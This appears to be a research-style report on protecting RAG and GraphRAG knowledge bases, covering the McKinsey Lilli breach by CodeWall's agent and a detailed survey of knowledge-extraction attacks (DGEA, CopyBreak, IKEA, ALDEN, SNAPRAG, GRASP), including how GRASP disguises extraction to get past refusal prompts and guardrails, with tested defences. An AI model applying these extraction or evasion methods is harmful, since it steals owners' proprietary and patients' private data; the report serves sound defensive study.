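# Protecting Proprietary Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Theft and Corruption

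## How retrieval systems use private data, and how the data can be stolen or corrupted

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search program first looks through a data store, called a knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model. The model then answers using both those passages and what it learned in training. The knowledge base may hold a company's reports, a hospital's guidelines, or millions of facts about drugs and genes.

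Retrieval-augmented generation became popular because a model's knowledge is fixed when training ends and does not include an organisation's private documents. Adding a file to a knowledge base is far easier than retraining the model. But the organisation then has some of its most valuable material in one searchable place, connected to a program that many people can query, and someone may steal or change that material.

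### From question to answer

Suppose a researcher at a drug company asks the company's assistant which drugs treat epithelioid sarcoma, a rare cancer, and also act on the protein that the gene EZH2 encodes. The question is an example from Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)*.

Much of the work happens beforehand, in a stage called indexing. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, describes how software cleans the documents, cuts them into chunks and runs each chunk through an embedding model. A chunk may be a sentence, a paragraph or a fixed length of text. The embedding model turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so two passages about the same disease get similar lists even if they share few words. The embeddings go into a vector database, which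 is designed to find similar lists quickly. The system must also keep the original text of each chunk, because the language model needs words to read. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting that stored text, which is odd because it is the part a thief can use without decoding.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into numbers too. The system then scores chunks by how close they lie to the question. A common score is the cosine similarity of the question's embedding *q* and the chunk's embedding *d*:

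similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator divides this sum by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their directions affect the score. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they are mostly unrelated. In top-k retrieval, the system keeps the *k* highest-scoring chunks, perhaps five or ten, and ignores the rest.

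Finally, the system puts the chosen chunks into a prompt with the question and some standing instructions, and the language model writes its answer. The model can compare the passages with one another and with what it learned in training, but the system is designed to make it rely on them. Anyone who controls what appears in the top *k* chunks therefore has considerable control over the answer.

Working products add further steps. The consulting firm McKinsey runs an internal assistant called Lilli, and in early 2025 Jacky Wright, then its chief technology and platform officer, explained to the news site The Stack how it worked. McKinsey had used OpenAI's embedding models to process the firm's knowledge into vector stores. Lilli searched by meaning and by keyword, aided by descriptive labels that another language model had written. A second program re-ranked the results, a proprietary filter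 checked their relevance, and the answer cited the source documents.

### The same facts as a graph

The database stores each chunk with no record of how it relates to the others, which is a weakness for questions like the one about sarcoma. One report may list the drugs that treat the disease, while another lists the drugs that act on EZH2. A similarity search may return either report, both, or a third that mentions the disease and the gene in passing. The model is left to work out which drug appears in both lists.

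A knowledge graph stores the connections themselves. Its nodes are entities, such as drugs, diseases and genes, and its edges are the relations between them. Each fact is a triple: entity, relation, entity. Two triples would settle the researcher's question:

- (Drug X, treats, epithelioid sarcoma)
- (Drug X, acts on, EZH2 protein)

RAG that uses a knowledge graph as its knowledge base is called GraphRAG. (Microsoft has released open-source software under the same name, which this report calls "Microsoft's GraphRAG".) Retrieval begins with entity linking, which matches the names in the question to nodes in the graph. The system then follows edges to collect every drug linked to the sarcoma node by a "treats" edge and every drug linked to the EZH2 node by an "acts on" edge, and it keeps the drugs that appear in both sets. Han and colleagues point out that embedding similarity alone cannot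 do this kind of retrieval.

Many questions do not spell out a path so neatly. For those, a typical system finds the node that best fits the question and fetches its neighbourhood: the nodes around it and the edges that join them. It writes this small piece of graph out as text and gives it to the model. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, put the procedure in a formula. For a question *q*, a graph *G* and a possible answer *a*:

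p(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ p(*a* | *q*, *G′*) · p(*G′* | *q*, *G*) ≈ p(*a* | *q*, *G\**)

In principle, the sum covers every piece *G′* of the graph and weights the answer each piece would support by the chance that the retriever picks it. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the graph's size, so real systems fetch one good piece, *G\**, and answer from that alone. A false triple next to a popular node will therefore reach the model repeatedly, which matters to both attackers and some defenders.

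Storing data as a graph improves retrieval for some questions and worsens it for others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, cite earlier tests in which GraphRAG was 13.4% less accurate than ordinary RAG on Natural Questions, a set of mostly factual questions, and did even worse where the answer depended on recent information. On HotpotQA, whose questions require joining several facts, graph retrieval improved reasoning by 4.5% but had 2.3 times the delay. A graph is therefore worth having where the data's value lies in its connections, as in drug discovery, but much less so for looking up a single fact.

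### What a knowledge base is worth

Companies do not publish what their knowledge graphs cost. The usual yardstick is Cyc, a long-running project in which experts wrote down everyday knowledge in a form that computers can reason with. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate from Paulheim (2018), *How much is a triple?*, that Cyc cost $120 million, or about $5.71 per statement, which implies some 21 million statements. This gives a sense of what a thief avoids spending on an expert-built graph, but it does not apply to graphs that software extracts from documents. It also measures what the facts cost to write, which may be far from what a competitor would pay for them.

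Wang and colleagues cite Pfizer's use of GraphRAG in drug discovery and Siemens's use of it in manufacturing. To show that theft is a real danger, they point to an engineer who took more than 14,000 files on Waymo's laser sensors and then joined a competitor, and to the 2020 hack of the European Medicines Agency, in which the intruders sought confidential data on the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine. Neither case involved a RAG system, but they show insiders and outsiders going after the kind of material that companies now load into one.

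### Four threats, by what the attacker can reach

Researchers usually sort attacks by where in the system they occur. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source document to final answer into six stages and places 135 studies along it. It separates attacks that plant content before retrieval, interfere with retrieval, work through the retrieved text, or extract private knowledge. Sorting attacks by what the attacker can reach is more useful to an owner choosing a defence, because the attacker's reach determines what the owner can still see.

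Copying the whole store gives the attacker everything at once and can take little skill. Bodea and colleagues list weak points such as documents in unprotected cloud folders, shared drives and email attachments, employees with access to every file, and vector databases with weak logins. The owner may notice the copying if the database keeps logs and somebody reads them, but may see nothing afterwards. A thief who runs the copy on private machines, which is known as private use, leaves the owner no queries to refuse or answers to test. Only protection built into the data can still work, such as encryption or, as Wang and colleagues propose, false facts that only a secret key can filter out.

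An attacker with only chat access can try an extraction attack, which recovers the contents of the knowledge base through questions. The owner can observe this attack better than any other because every query passes through the owner's system. That system can record who asked, which chunks it retrieved and what the model replied, and it can refuse or limit any part of the exchange. It is hard to tell a thief from a customer with many questions, since some of the attacks that Xu and colleagues survey use no openly suspicious instructions. If the attack succeeds, the thief holds a partial copy, and the owner can't see what the thief does with it.

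The operator of another service may also index the owner's documents without permission. This may not require a break-in, since the documents might be on the open web, or the operator might have a licence to read them but not to feed them to a chatbot. The owner cannot inspect the operator's database or logs, but can often use the service like any other customer. The owner can therefore put a watermark, a hidden signal, in the documents beforehand and later look for it in the service's answers to probe queries. If the service is closed to the owner, the watermark is useless because the owner cannot query the service, as with a private copy.

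Attackers who seek write access want to change what the system tells its users. Some break into the database. Others only need to publish a web page or submit a file that the system will later index, which requires no access to the model or the user's question. When outsiders plant harmful content in the knowledge base, it is called poisoning. The owner can inspect the store, the answers and any change history that was kept, but has no way to know which of several million passages is false.

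Research effort does not match this last threat well. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues counted, 42 plant content before retrieval. Of the 56 defence papers, only 4 focus on protecting the knowledge base itself, for instance by checking a document's source before admitting it. Most of the other defences act later, and many of them search for abnormal text, but newer attacks use fluent passages that blend in with their surroundings. Paper counts are a rough measure because one good defence can counter many attacks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of ten to one.

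### The Lilli case

A single flaw can expose a system to several of these threats at once. McKinsey's Lilli became the best-known example in early 2026. The firm launched it in 2023, and more than 70% of its staff had adopted it. McKinsey says Lilli draws on nearly a hundred years of the firm's insights and knowledge.

On 28 February 2026 an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a security startup, found a way into a McKinsey system. The break-in took two hours and $20 of computing. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model to pick out prominent organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws, and that it chose McKinsey.

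CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, describes the steps. The agent found the technical documentation for Lilli's programming interface on the open internet. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which Lilli accepts requests from other software), 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. Lilli's code handled the content of each search safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into the command it sent to the database, so an attacker could put part of a command in a field name and the database would run it. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest in web software, but here it was in an unusual place, and a widely used scanner that CodeWall also tried did not find it. The database's error messages repeated the field names, and the agent used them over fifteen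 attempts to work out the structure of the command, until it received real data. A second flaw let the agent read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey replied, closed the open endpoints and took the documentation offline the next day. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had fixed the flaw within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found "no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed clients' data or confidential information. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said the files whose names were exposed were stored separately.

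| Material | What CodeWall reported | McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | No evidence of unauthorised access to client data |
| Files | 728,000, with sensitive names and download addresses | Files "never at risk", according to the person close to the firm |
| RAG document chunks | 3.68 million, readable, with storage paths and metadata | Absent from the statement |
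| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations readable, and prompts open to rewriting | Absent from the statement |

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different things. A security commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026), separates what an intruder could have reached, what the intruder opened, and what the intruder took. CodeWall's large figures describe what could have been reached. It published no screenshots or other proof, and the figures may count database rows rather than records that the agent retrieved. CodeWall says the agent did open some data, seeing at least one real employee identifier and reading search histories. There is no public evidence that the agent took any data. CodeWall says that it looked at no more than it needed to confirm the flaws and their extent, and that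 the agent stopped trying to open files once it had found them.

The 3.68 million chunks matter most for RAG, but there is little public information about them. CodeWall calls them the entire knowledge base and says that anyone could read them. News reports often combine this with its separate claim of "full read and write access" to Lilli's production database. But CodeWall lists the chunks among what the agent found beyond that database, and never expressly says that the agent could alter them. McKinsey's denial covers client data but not the firm's own decades of research, so it leaves open whether anybody read the chunks.

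CodeWall says an intruder could have altered Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that tell the model how to answer and what to refuse. They were stored in the production database, where a single command could have rewritten them for every consultant in the firm. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, sensibly concludes that the way in was ordinary bad web security and that the AI made the consequences worse. He notes that if a system keeps its retrieval settings in the same database, an intruder can change which passages it fetches without fooling the model.

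There are reasons to discount some of CodeWall's account. The company sells this kind of testing, and according to the Financial Times, Price was its only employee. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* finds the flaw credible but doubts that the blog post proves full read and write access within two hours, because this type of injection usually extracts data slowly. It also questions whether McKinsey's reporting policy permitted anyone to probe Lilli's live database, though Price maintains that it did. However, McKinsey confirmed that the vulnerability was real, and Price says McKinsey's security team read and amended the blog post before publication.

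CodeWall also claimed that a rewritten prompt leaves no trace in the logs. According to the commentary, that depends on whether the owner records database changes and keeps old versions of its prompts. The forensic finding of "no evidence" of earlier intruders likewise depends on the logs the investigators had, which McKinsey has not described. Lilli had been running for more than two years when the agent found the flaw, and McKinsey's own scanners had missed it throughout. If someone had copied the chunks in 2024 and loaded them into a private system, McKinsey could have found out only from the logs.

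## Extracting a knowledge base by asking it questions

CodeWall's agent needed a software flaw to get into Lilli. An extraction attack needs only an account and a series of well-chosen queries.

*The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of an extraction query, which has two parts. The "information" part determines which passages the retriever fetches. An attacker who wants phone numbers might use words that tend to come before a phone number in an email. One who wants as much of the store as possible might use random sentences from the web, so that each query fetches different passages. The "command" part gets the model to copy out whatever the retriever has fetched. Without it, the model writes an ordinary answer that leaves out most of the fetched text.

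The two parts of the query interfere with each other because the retriever turns the whole query into a single embedding. Zeng and colleagues found that a long command narrowed the range of passages fetched, possibly because the same words then made up most of every query. With a very short command, the retriever fetched a wide range of passages, but the model often failed to copy anything. A command of intermediate length worked best. Their test store held 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and returned two per query. In 250 queries, the attack fetched 452 different emails, and GPT-3.5-turbo produced 208 distinct passages that closely resembled the stored text.

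Another early paper, *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), reported that RAG systems with larger models are more vulnerable to extraction. One would expect this if copying text on command depends mostly on following instructions well. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks against fourteen models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash, and found that models that followed instructions better tended to leak more.

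They also found that the two parts of the query contribute independently, so multiplying their separate success rates gives a good estimate of the total leak. They tested Zeng and colleagues' attack on Gemini-3-flash with a store of scientific texts. The queries fetched 37.7% as many different chunks as a perfect attack would have, and 99% of the queries got the model to copy something. The product, 37.3%, matches the leakage they measured. An owner who halves either rate should therefore roughly halve the theft.

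### Adaptive attacks

Zeng and colleagues chose their queries in advance, which wastes more and more of them as the stolen collection grows. Later attacks use what they have already extracted to choose the next query.

The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in 2024, picks a target embedding as far as possible from those of the passages it already has. It then swaps tokens (words and word fragments) in the query and keeps the swaps that bring the query's embedding closer to the target. The finished query is usually gibberish, but it can retrieve passages that the attacker has not seen.

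CopyBreak, also called RAG-Thief, uses a second language model to write its queries. The queries alternate between sentences on new subjects and guesses at the text just before or after a stolen passage. A good guess resembles the neighbouring chunk of the original document, so the retriever fetches that chunk.

IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack) lists topics that the knowledge base probably covers and asks natural questions about them. It returns more often to topics that produced useful answers, and to similar topics, and less often to unproductive ones. To the owner, the attacker looks like a curious customer. However, the attacker gets only the model's paraphrase of the stored text, because the questions don't tell the model to copy it.

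*Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated the whole process with a freely available language model on the attacker's side, and aimed to cover the entire store. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) improved on it by estimating which topics the store contains and in what proportions. After each answer, ALDEN extracts keywords from the stolen text and groups similar ones. It takes the most central keyword of each group as an "anchor", weighted to reflect the group's size. Because common topics would otherwise trap the attack in a loop by prompting more queries about the same topics, ALDEN reduces the weight of frequent topics over time.

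To write the next query, it takes the heaviest anchor and adds several others that lie as far as possible from those already chosen. A language model drafts a query for each, and ALDEN scores every draft:

score = *w* · (1 − max *J*)

Here *w* is the combined weight of the draft's topics. *J* is the number of topics the draft shares with an earlier query, divided by the number of distinct topics across the two. The formula uses the largest *J* for any earlier query, so a draft that repeats an old query scores near zero however popular its topic is.

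ALDEN extracted 574 different chunks in 250 queries to a medical store that returned three chunks per query, while *Pirates of the RAG*, the best of the five older attacks, extracted 445. Lyu and colleagues put the token cost at about $0.022 for all 250 queries, and at roughly 26 seconds per query the attack would take under two hours. Giving ALDEN the store's true mix of topics improved its results only slightly, which suggests that an attacker gains little from knowing the store's contents in advance. That result comes from Llama 2, an old model, and a system with no built-in defences.

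### What the benchmark's scores mean

Each of these attacks was first tested with its own data, models and measures of success. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six of them on the same tests: DGEA, CopyBreak, IKEA and three simpler attacks that generate queries at random. The tests used four stores, which held conversations between patients and doctors, Enron emails, text from the Harry Potter books, and Pokémon encyclopedia entries. Every attack except IKEA used the same command, so differences in what those five fetched came from the information part.

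The benchmark scores retrieval and generation separately. Suppose the attacker sends *n* queries, the retriever fetches the sets of items *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, and *D\** is the set of items the attacker wants. Then:

retrieval effectiveness = |(*R*₁ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ) ∩ *D\**| / (|*R*₁| + … + |*R*ₙ|)

The numerator counts each wanted item once, no matter how often it came back. The denominator counts everything fetched, including repeats.

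For generation, the benchmark compares each answer *A*ᵢ with the items fetched for it, using a similarity score ψ:

generation effectiveness = (ψ(*A*₁, *R*₁) + … + ψ(*A*ₙ, *R*ₙ)) / (|*R*₁| + … + |*R*ₙ|)

One version of ψ measures shared wording and another measures closeness in meaning. A combined score puts the two stages together. If *S*ᵢ contains only those items in *R*ᵢ that the model reproduced with a similarity above a set threshold, then:

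combined effectiveness = |(*S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ) ∩ *D\**| / (|*R*₁| + … + |*R*ₙ|)

Finally, the attack success rate is the share of queries that fetched at least one wanted item and produced an answer that another language model judged informative.

Retrieval effectiveness is measured against the number of items fetched, not the size of the store, so it can fall even as the attacker reaches more of the store. Suppose a store holds 10,000 documents, the attacker wants all of them, and the system fetches five per query. After 200 queries, it has fetched 1,000 items. If 600 of these are different documents, retrieval effectiveness is 60%, but the attack has reached only 6% of the store. If the attacker continues to 2,000 queries and the 10,000 items fetched include 3,000 different documents, retrieval effectiveness drops to 30%, while the share of the store reached rises to 30%. In Zeng and colleagues'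 Enron test, the 500 emails fetched included 452 different ones, which is about 90% of the emails fetched but only 0.09% of the 500,000 in the store.

The table shows the benchmark's average retrieval scores without defences. The last column gives the scores after Qi and colleagues modified each attack to keep its queries different from one another.

| Attack | Retrieval effectiveness (%) | With more varied queries (%) |
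|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Random embeddings | 56.9 | 71.8 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 35.5 |
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 25.1 |
| Random text | 11.7 | 12.4 |

Targeting random embeddings works almost as well as DGEA's careful search, and better when the queries have to differ. The random-embedding attack takes its targets from the embeddings of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which are distributed much like those of the texts in the knowledge base. Random tokens seem more varied but tend to retrieve the same documents repeatedly, because strings of unrelated word fragments don't resemble real text. CopyBreak performs worse because the text it guesses overlaps with passages it has already extracted.

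IKEA does worse at the second stage, as expected, because it gives no command. On a store of Vietnamese medical questions, DGEA scored 98.99% for shared wording and IKEA scored 1.98%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IKEA, because the benchmark checks its single-paragraph answer against all the fetched items joined together, so even an accurate summary would score poorly. A paraphrase may be all the thief needs if the store is valuable more for its facts than its wording. Defences also change the ranking considerably, and IKEA benefits from looking harmless when a system has them.

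### Why DGEA needs the right embedding model

DGEA does this well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the retriever. The attacker calculates where a query will land in the embedding space by running it through a local model. If the retriever uses another model, the gibberish that DGEA produces may land somewhere else, because different models won't necessarily embed gibberish in similar ways. When Qi and colleagues paired different models, DGEA's retrieval score fell sharply. IKEA and CopyBreak scored about the same either way, since their queries are in normal language and any competent embedding model will place a question about asthma near documents about asthma.

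The results in *LeakDojo* fit this account. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know how the RAG system is set up. Against Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5.1, DGEA fetched only 6% to 17% as many different chunks as a perfect attack would have, even though the models followed its command almost every time.

Keeping the embedding model secret may not protect the owner for long. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes queries that retrieve different passages depending on which model a system uses, so an attacker can identify the model from the results. The queries worked in tests on AnythingLLM, a RAG framework, where the attacker could see the retrieved passages.

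Newer work also suggests that an attack can search by embedding without having the target's embedding model. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stolen chunk and replaces some of its tokens until a local embedding model places the new version far from both the original and earlier queries. It makes up to six versions of each chunk, at different distances, and sends the most distant ones first. In the paper's tests, the local model was never the one the target used. The method probably transfers between embedding models better than DGEA because each query begins as real text from the store and keeps some of its vocabulary.

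### How much of a store an attacker can take

Coşğun and colleagues measured the share of the store stolen. They attacked five RAG systems, each with 1,000 documents, and counted a document as recovered if the stolen text matched its wording closely enough. SNAPRAG recovered 68.5% to 79.3% of three stores with 2,000 queries each, and 92.1% and 96.9% of the other two with 1,000 each. It needed between 208 and 997 queries to recover half a store. *Pirates of the RAG* needed 1.4 to 6.8 times as many.

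One patient user could therefore extract a small store, but a large one would take far more queries. CodeWall counted 3.68 million chunks in Lilli, and taking them all would require 368,000 queries even if every query returned ten new chunks. Real attacks would need far more, because repeats become common as the stolen share grows. An attacker who wants all of a store that size would do better to look for a flaw like the one CodeWall found. Questions are better suited to extracting the most valuable part, such as everything on one drug or one client.

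An attack's success also varies widely with the model that writes the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that *Pirates of the RAG* extracted 88.3% of the ideal maximum from Enron emails with Gemini-3-flash, but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. CopyBreak extracted 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3. An owner who sees little leakage when testing one attack therefore still knows little about how the system would withstand others. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) extends extraction to multimodal RAG, whose stores hold more than text.

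### Graphs leak more per token

How the owner prepares the data affects how much each query reveals. Qi and colleagues stored the same medical conversations and emails as whole documents, as fixed-length chunks that overlapped by 20%, and as triples. For each attack, they divided the number of important private facts fetched by the number of tokens retrieved, because one chunk can contain as much as a dozen triples, which would make a count of stolen items meaningless.

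Fixed-length chunks leaked the least on this measure, because cutting a document at arbitrary points splits facts in two and the overlaps make the attacker fetch the same words twice. Triples leaked much more than either kind of text, since a triple is nearly all fact. The measure reflects the density of facts, so this result does not mean that an attacker can take a larger share of a graph. But density makes theft cheaper, because services often charge by the token and limit the length of answers.

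In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared ordinary RAG with Microsoft's GraphRAG and the lighter LightRAG. They built each system from 5,000 Enron emails or 5,000 medical conversations and sent 250 queries per test. A general command to repeat the context barely worked on the graph systems, because the model summarised it instead. A command that asked specifically for entities, relations and their full descriptions worked far better. In attacks seeking particular information from the Enron emails, with Qwen-Turbo writing the answers, Microsoft's GraphRAG revealed 73.6% of the entities and 74.0% of the relations it had retrieved, compared with 10.2% and 6.3% for ordinary RAG.

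Part of this gap arises because the graph systems already had lists of entities and relations, while in ordinary RAG the model had to work them out from prose. But in an untargeted attack on the Enron graph, only 109 of the 5,906 excerpts that the model repeated word for word came from the original emails. The rest were descriptions that a language model had written while building the graph. An owner who mainly wants to protect the wording of the source documents might be safer with a graph, but the graph itself, which may have cost more to make, is more exposed.

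These percentages are again shares of what the system retrieved. Liu and colleagues also tracked how much of the whole graph the attack revealed. In the medical test, this share rose from about 5% of all entities after 50 queries to more than 27% after 250. The same attack revealed 68.6% of the entities retrieved, so the two measures can differ by a factor of more than two even on a small graph.

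### GRASP and defended graphs

Commands like these are easy to stop because they make the attacker's aim obvious. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, added a few lines to the system prompt of Microsoft's GraphRAG that forbade the model to copy retrieved data or reveal the graph's structure. GPT-4o-mini then refused every query that used Liu and colleagues' graph commands. When other attacks did get an answer, the model often reworded the retrieved data, so triples in the stolen graph no longer matched the originals. For example, "reports to" might become "answers to", or a company's full name might become an abbreviation.

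Song and colleagues designed the GRASP attack to get past this. It picks one entity and tries to rebuild that entity's immediate neighbourhood instead of taking the whole graph. GRASP presents the job as routine data processing and never asks the model to disclose anything. It also asks for the results in a fixed format with a separate identifier for each relation.

Requesting an identifier with each triple raised the share of real relations among those GRASP got back from 34.4% to 64.9%, even though the identifiers need not exist in the data. Without identifiers, most of the false relations combined genuine parts of different relations, such as the first entity of one with the second entity of another. Having to label each relation seems to make the model treat it as a separate record.

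GRASP also changes its queries as it goes. It begins with the same query each time, and once new relations become scarce it switches among four variations. One moves to a different subject area, another looks for more relations of known types, a third looks for new types, and a cautious fourth collects whatever remains. GRASP favours the variations that have recently worked, and it decides when to stop with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see:

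expected new relations from the next query ≈ *f*₁ / *W*

Here *W* is the number of recent queries and *f*₁ is the number of relations that appeared exactly once in them. If many relations have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. If nearly every relation is a repeat, the attacker has little left to find. GRASP stops when the estimate falls below 0.3.

Song and colleagues tested GRASP on 50 entities in each of two graphs, again from Enron emails and medical conversations, with at most ten queries per entity. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are real) and recall (the share of real relations that the attack reported):

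F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A relation counted only if both entities, its type and its direction were correct. For comparison, the researchers adapted DGEA and CopyBreak to query for graph data.

| Model writing the answers | DGEA, Enron | CopyBreak, Enron | GRASP, Enron | GRASP, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.1 | 33.3 | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 63.1 |
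| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.6 | 37.2 | 73.3 | 74.9 |

The older attacks mostly failed against GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but GRASP did better against both than against GPT-4o-mini. Better models seem to be good at both refusing blatant requests and carrying out precise tasks that look legitimate. This qualifies the finding that models leak more as they get better at following instructions, since safety training can cancel that effect for crude commands, but so far not for well-disguised ones.

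With only three queries per entity, GRASP reached an F1 of 63.2 against GPT-4o-mini, nearly as high as with ten. In one medical case it recovered every relation around a patient, including the diagnosis, the doctor and the prescribed drugs. Enlarging the Enron graph to more than 50,000 documents lowered GRASP's F1 against the same model from 65.6 to 52.7.

The attacker does not need to know in advance which entities to ask about. Song and colleagues used 29 preliminary queries to collect 779 possible entity names, 700 of which were real, and GRASP scored 54.9 when it worked from that list. GRASP can also move outwards by treating each newly found neighbour as the next target. From 50 starting entities, it recovered 23,916 correct relations three steps away, although errors had built up by then and F1 had fallen to 33.8.

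The 50 Enron neighbourhoods contained 634 relations. Against GPT-4o-mini, GRASP recovered 54.1% of them, the adapted DGEA 35.0%, and the adapted CopyBreak 33.6%. Every attack missed the same 191 relations, about 30% of the total. Most of these were minor relations of well-connected entities. They were rarely among the ten relations that the system fetched for a query, so the model rarely had them to reveal.

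## Blocking extraction while the system answers

A RAG system can stop an extraction query at several points. It can refuse the question, drop weakly related passages, tell the model what not to reveal, or make the model summarise. Qi and colleagues tested one defence of each kind against the six attacks in their benchmark and found that attacks that used ordinary-looking questions were the hardest to stop.

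### Screening the question

A query filter uses a language model to check, before retrieval, whether a query is a request for the stored text itself. If it is, the system refuses and retrieves nothing. In the benchmark, this filter blocked most queries from the five attacks that command the model to copy. It failed against IKEA because it checks only the wording of a query, and IKEA's questions contain no command.

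Honest users who need exact wording are most at risk of being refused. For example, a lawyer who asks for the full text of a clause makes much the same request as a thief. Qi and colleagues measured how many attacks the filter stopped, but not how many of these legitimate requests it refused.

Song and colleagues tested four filters against their GRASP attack, which presents extraction from a graph as routine data processing. They trained a small classifier to separate older extraction prompts from ordinary questions. It scored 100% in validation but blocked only 25.9% of GRASP's queries. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, blocked 19.4%, and OpenAI's moderation service, which looks for harmful content, blocked none. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocked 61.3%, even after the researchers cut the attack's opening lines to avoid the service's prompt-injection filter. But GRASP's F1 on the Enron graph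 fell only from 66.1 to 47.1, because a few successful queries per target are enough.

Filters can also work less well outside English. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a filter that blocked extraction prompts in English but allowed 7.5% leakage for Arabic queries and 17.5% for Swahili queries.

### A minimum similarity for retrieved passages

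Top-k retrieval returns *k* passages even if they match the question poorly. A similarity threshold also requires each passage to score above a fixed minimum. This weakens attacks whose queries don't resemble anything in the store. On the benchmark's medical data, queries from DGEA and the random-embedding attack mostly scored around 0.2 against the passages they fetched, while those from IKEA and CopyBreak scored around 0.4.

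The table gives retrieval effectiveness (%), averaged over four stores. For the last column, Qi and colleagues also required the queries within each attack to differ from one another.

| Attack | No defence | Threshold | Threshold, more varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Random embeddings | 56.9 | 28.7 | 36.8 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
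| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Random text | 11.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

IKEA scores higher with the defence than without it, but does not necessarily steal more documents. The score is the number of different documents fetched divided by the total number of items fetched, so it can rise when the system fetches fewer items. Suppose 200 queries fetch 1,000 items, including 245 different documents, for a score of 24.5%. A threshold then removes 600 items, mostly passages that keep coming back because they loosely match many questions. If the remaining 400 include 125 different documents, the score rises to 31.3%, although the attacker gets about half as many documents.

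For a fixed list of queries, a threshold can reduce but not increase the number of different documents an attacker gets. IKEA adapts its queries to earlier answers, so the threshold may also have changed those queries. With the threshold, IKEA's score fell slightly, from 15.8 to 13.7 on Chinese medical data and from 24.2 to 22.2 on Vietnamese medical data.

The same arithmetic understates the defence's effect against DGEA. Filtering cannot increase the number of items fetched, so a fall from 60.9 to 24.0 means that the number of different documents DGEA reached dropped by at least 61%, and probably by more.

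Raising the threshold to between 0.5 and 0.7 reduced the success rate of nearly every attack, including IKEA, to close to zero. But the recall of useful documents dropped sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. This would probably most affect people who ask short or vague questions, or who use different words from the documents. In an early test by Zeng and colleagues, cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a threshold strict enough to reduce copying also lowered answer quality, measured by wording shared with a reference answer, from 0.39 to 0.13.

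A milder filter protects less. Song and colleagues tuned theirs to keep the loss of answer quality below 7%, and GRASP's F1 fell from 66.1 to 42.9. Replacing names, email addresses and account names with blanks lowered F1 to 40.5, with a similar loss of answer quality.

### Telling the model to refuse or summarise

Once the passages have reached the model, the owner can add a standing instruction not to reveal raw or private text. This takes little effort, and in the benchmark it reduced copying by most attacks that use explicit commands. It did much less against IKEA, because a normal answer to a normal question does not look like a disclosure. It barely affected GRASP, whose F1 against GPT-4o-mini fell from 66.1 to 65.6. Telling the model to reply with a fixed rejection message whenever it detected an attempt to extract the graph lowered F1 only to 60.1. Ordinary answers lost little quality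 in these tests, but the instruction is bound to frustrate users who have a good reason to want a quotation.

A summarising defence tells the model to condense the retrieved text to what the question requires. If the text is unrelated to the question, the summary should be empty, so gibberish queries may return nothing. On Vietnamese medical data, summarising cut the shared-wording score from 100.0 to 4.17 for random-token queries and from 98.99 to 12.88 for DGEA. It was less effective on Chinese medical data, where the random-token score fell from 60.7 to 36.1. Retrieval scores hardly changed, because the model still receives the same passages.

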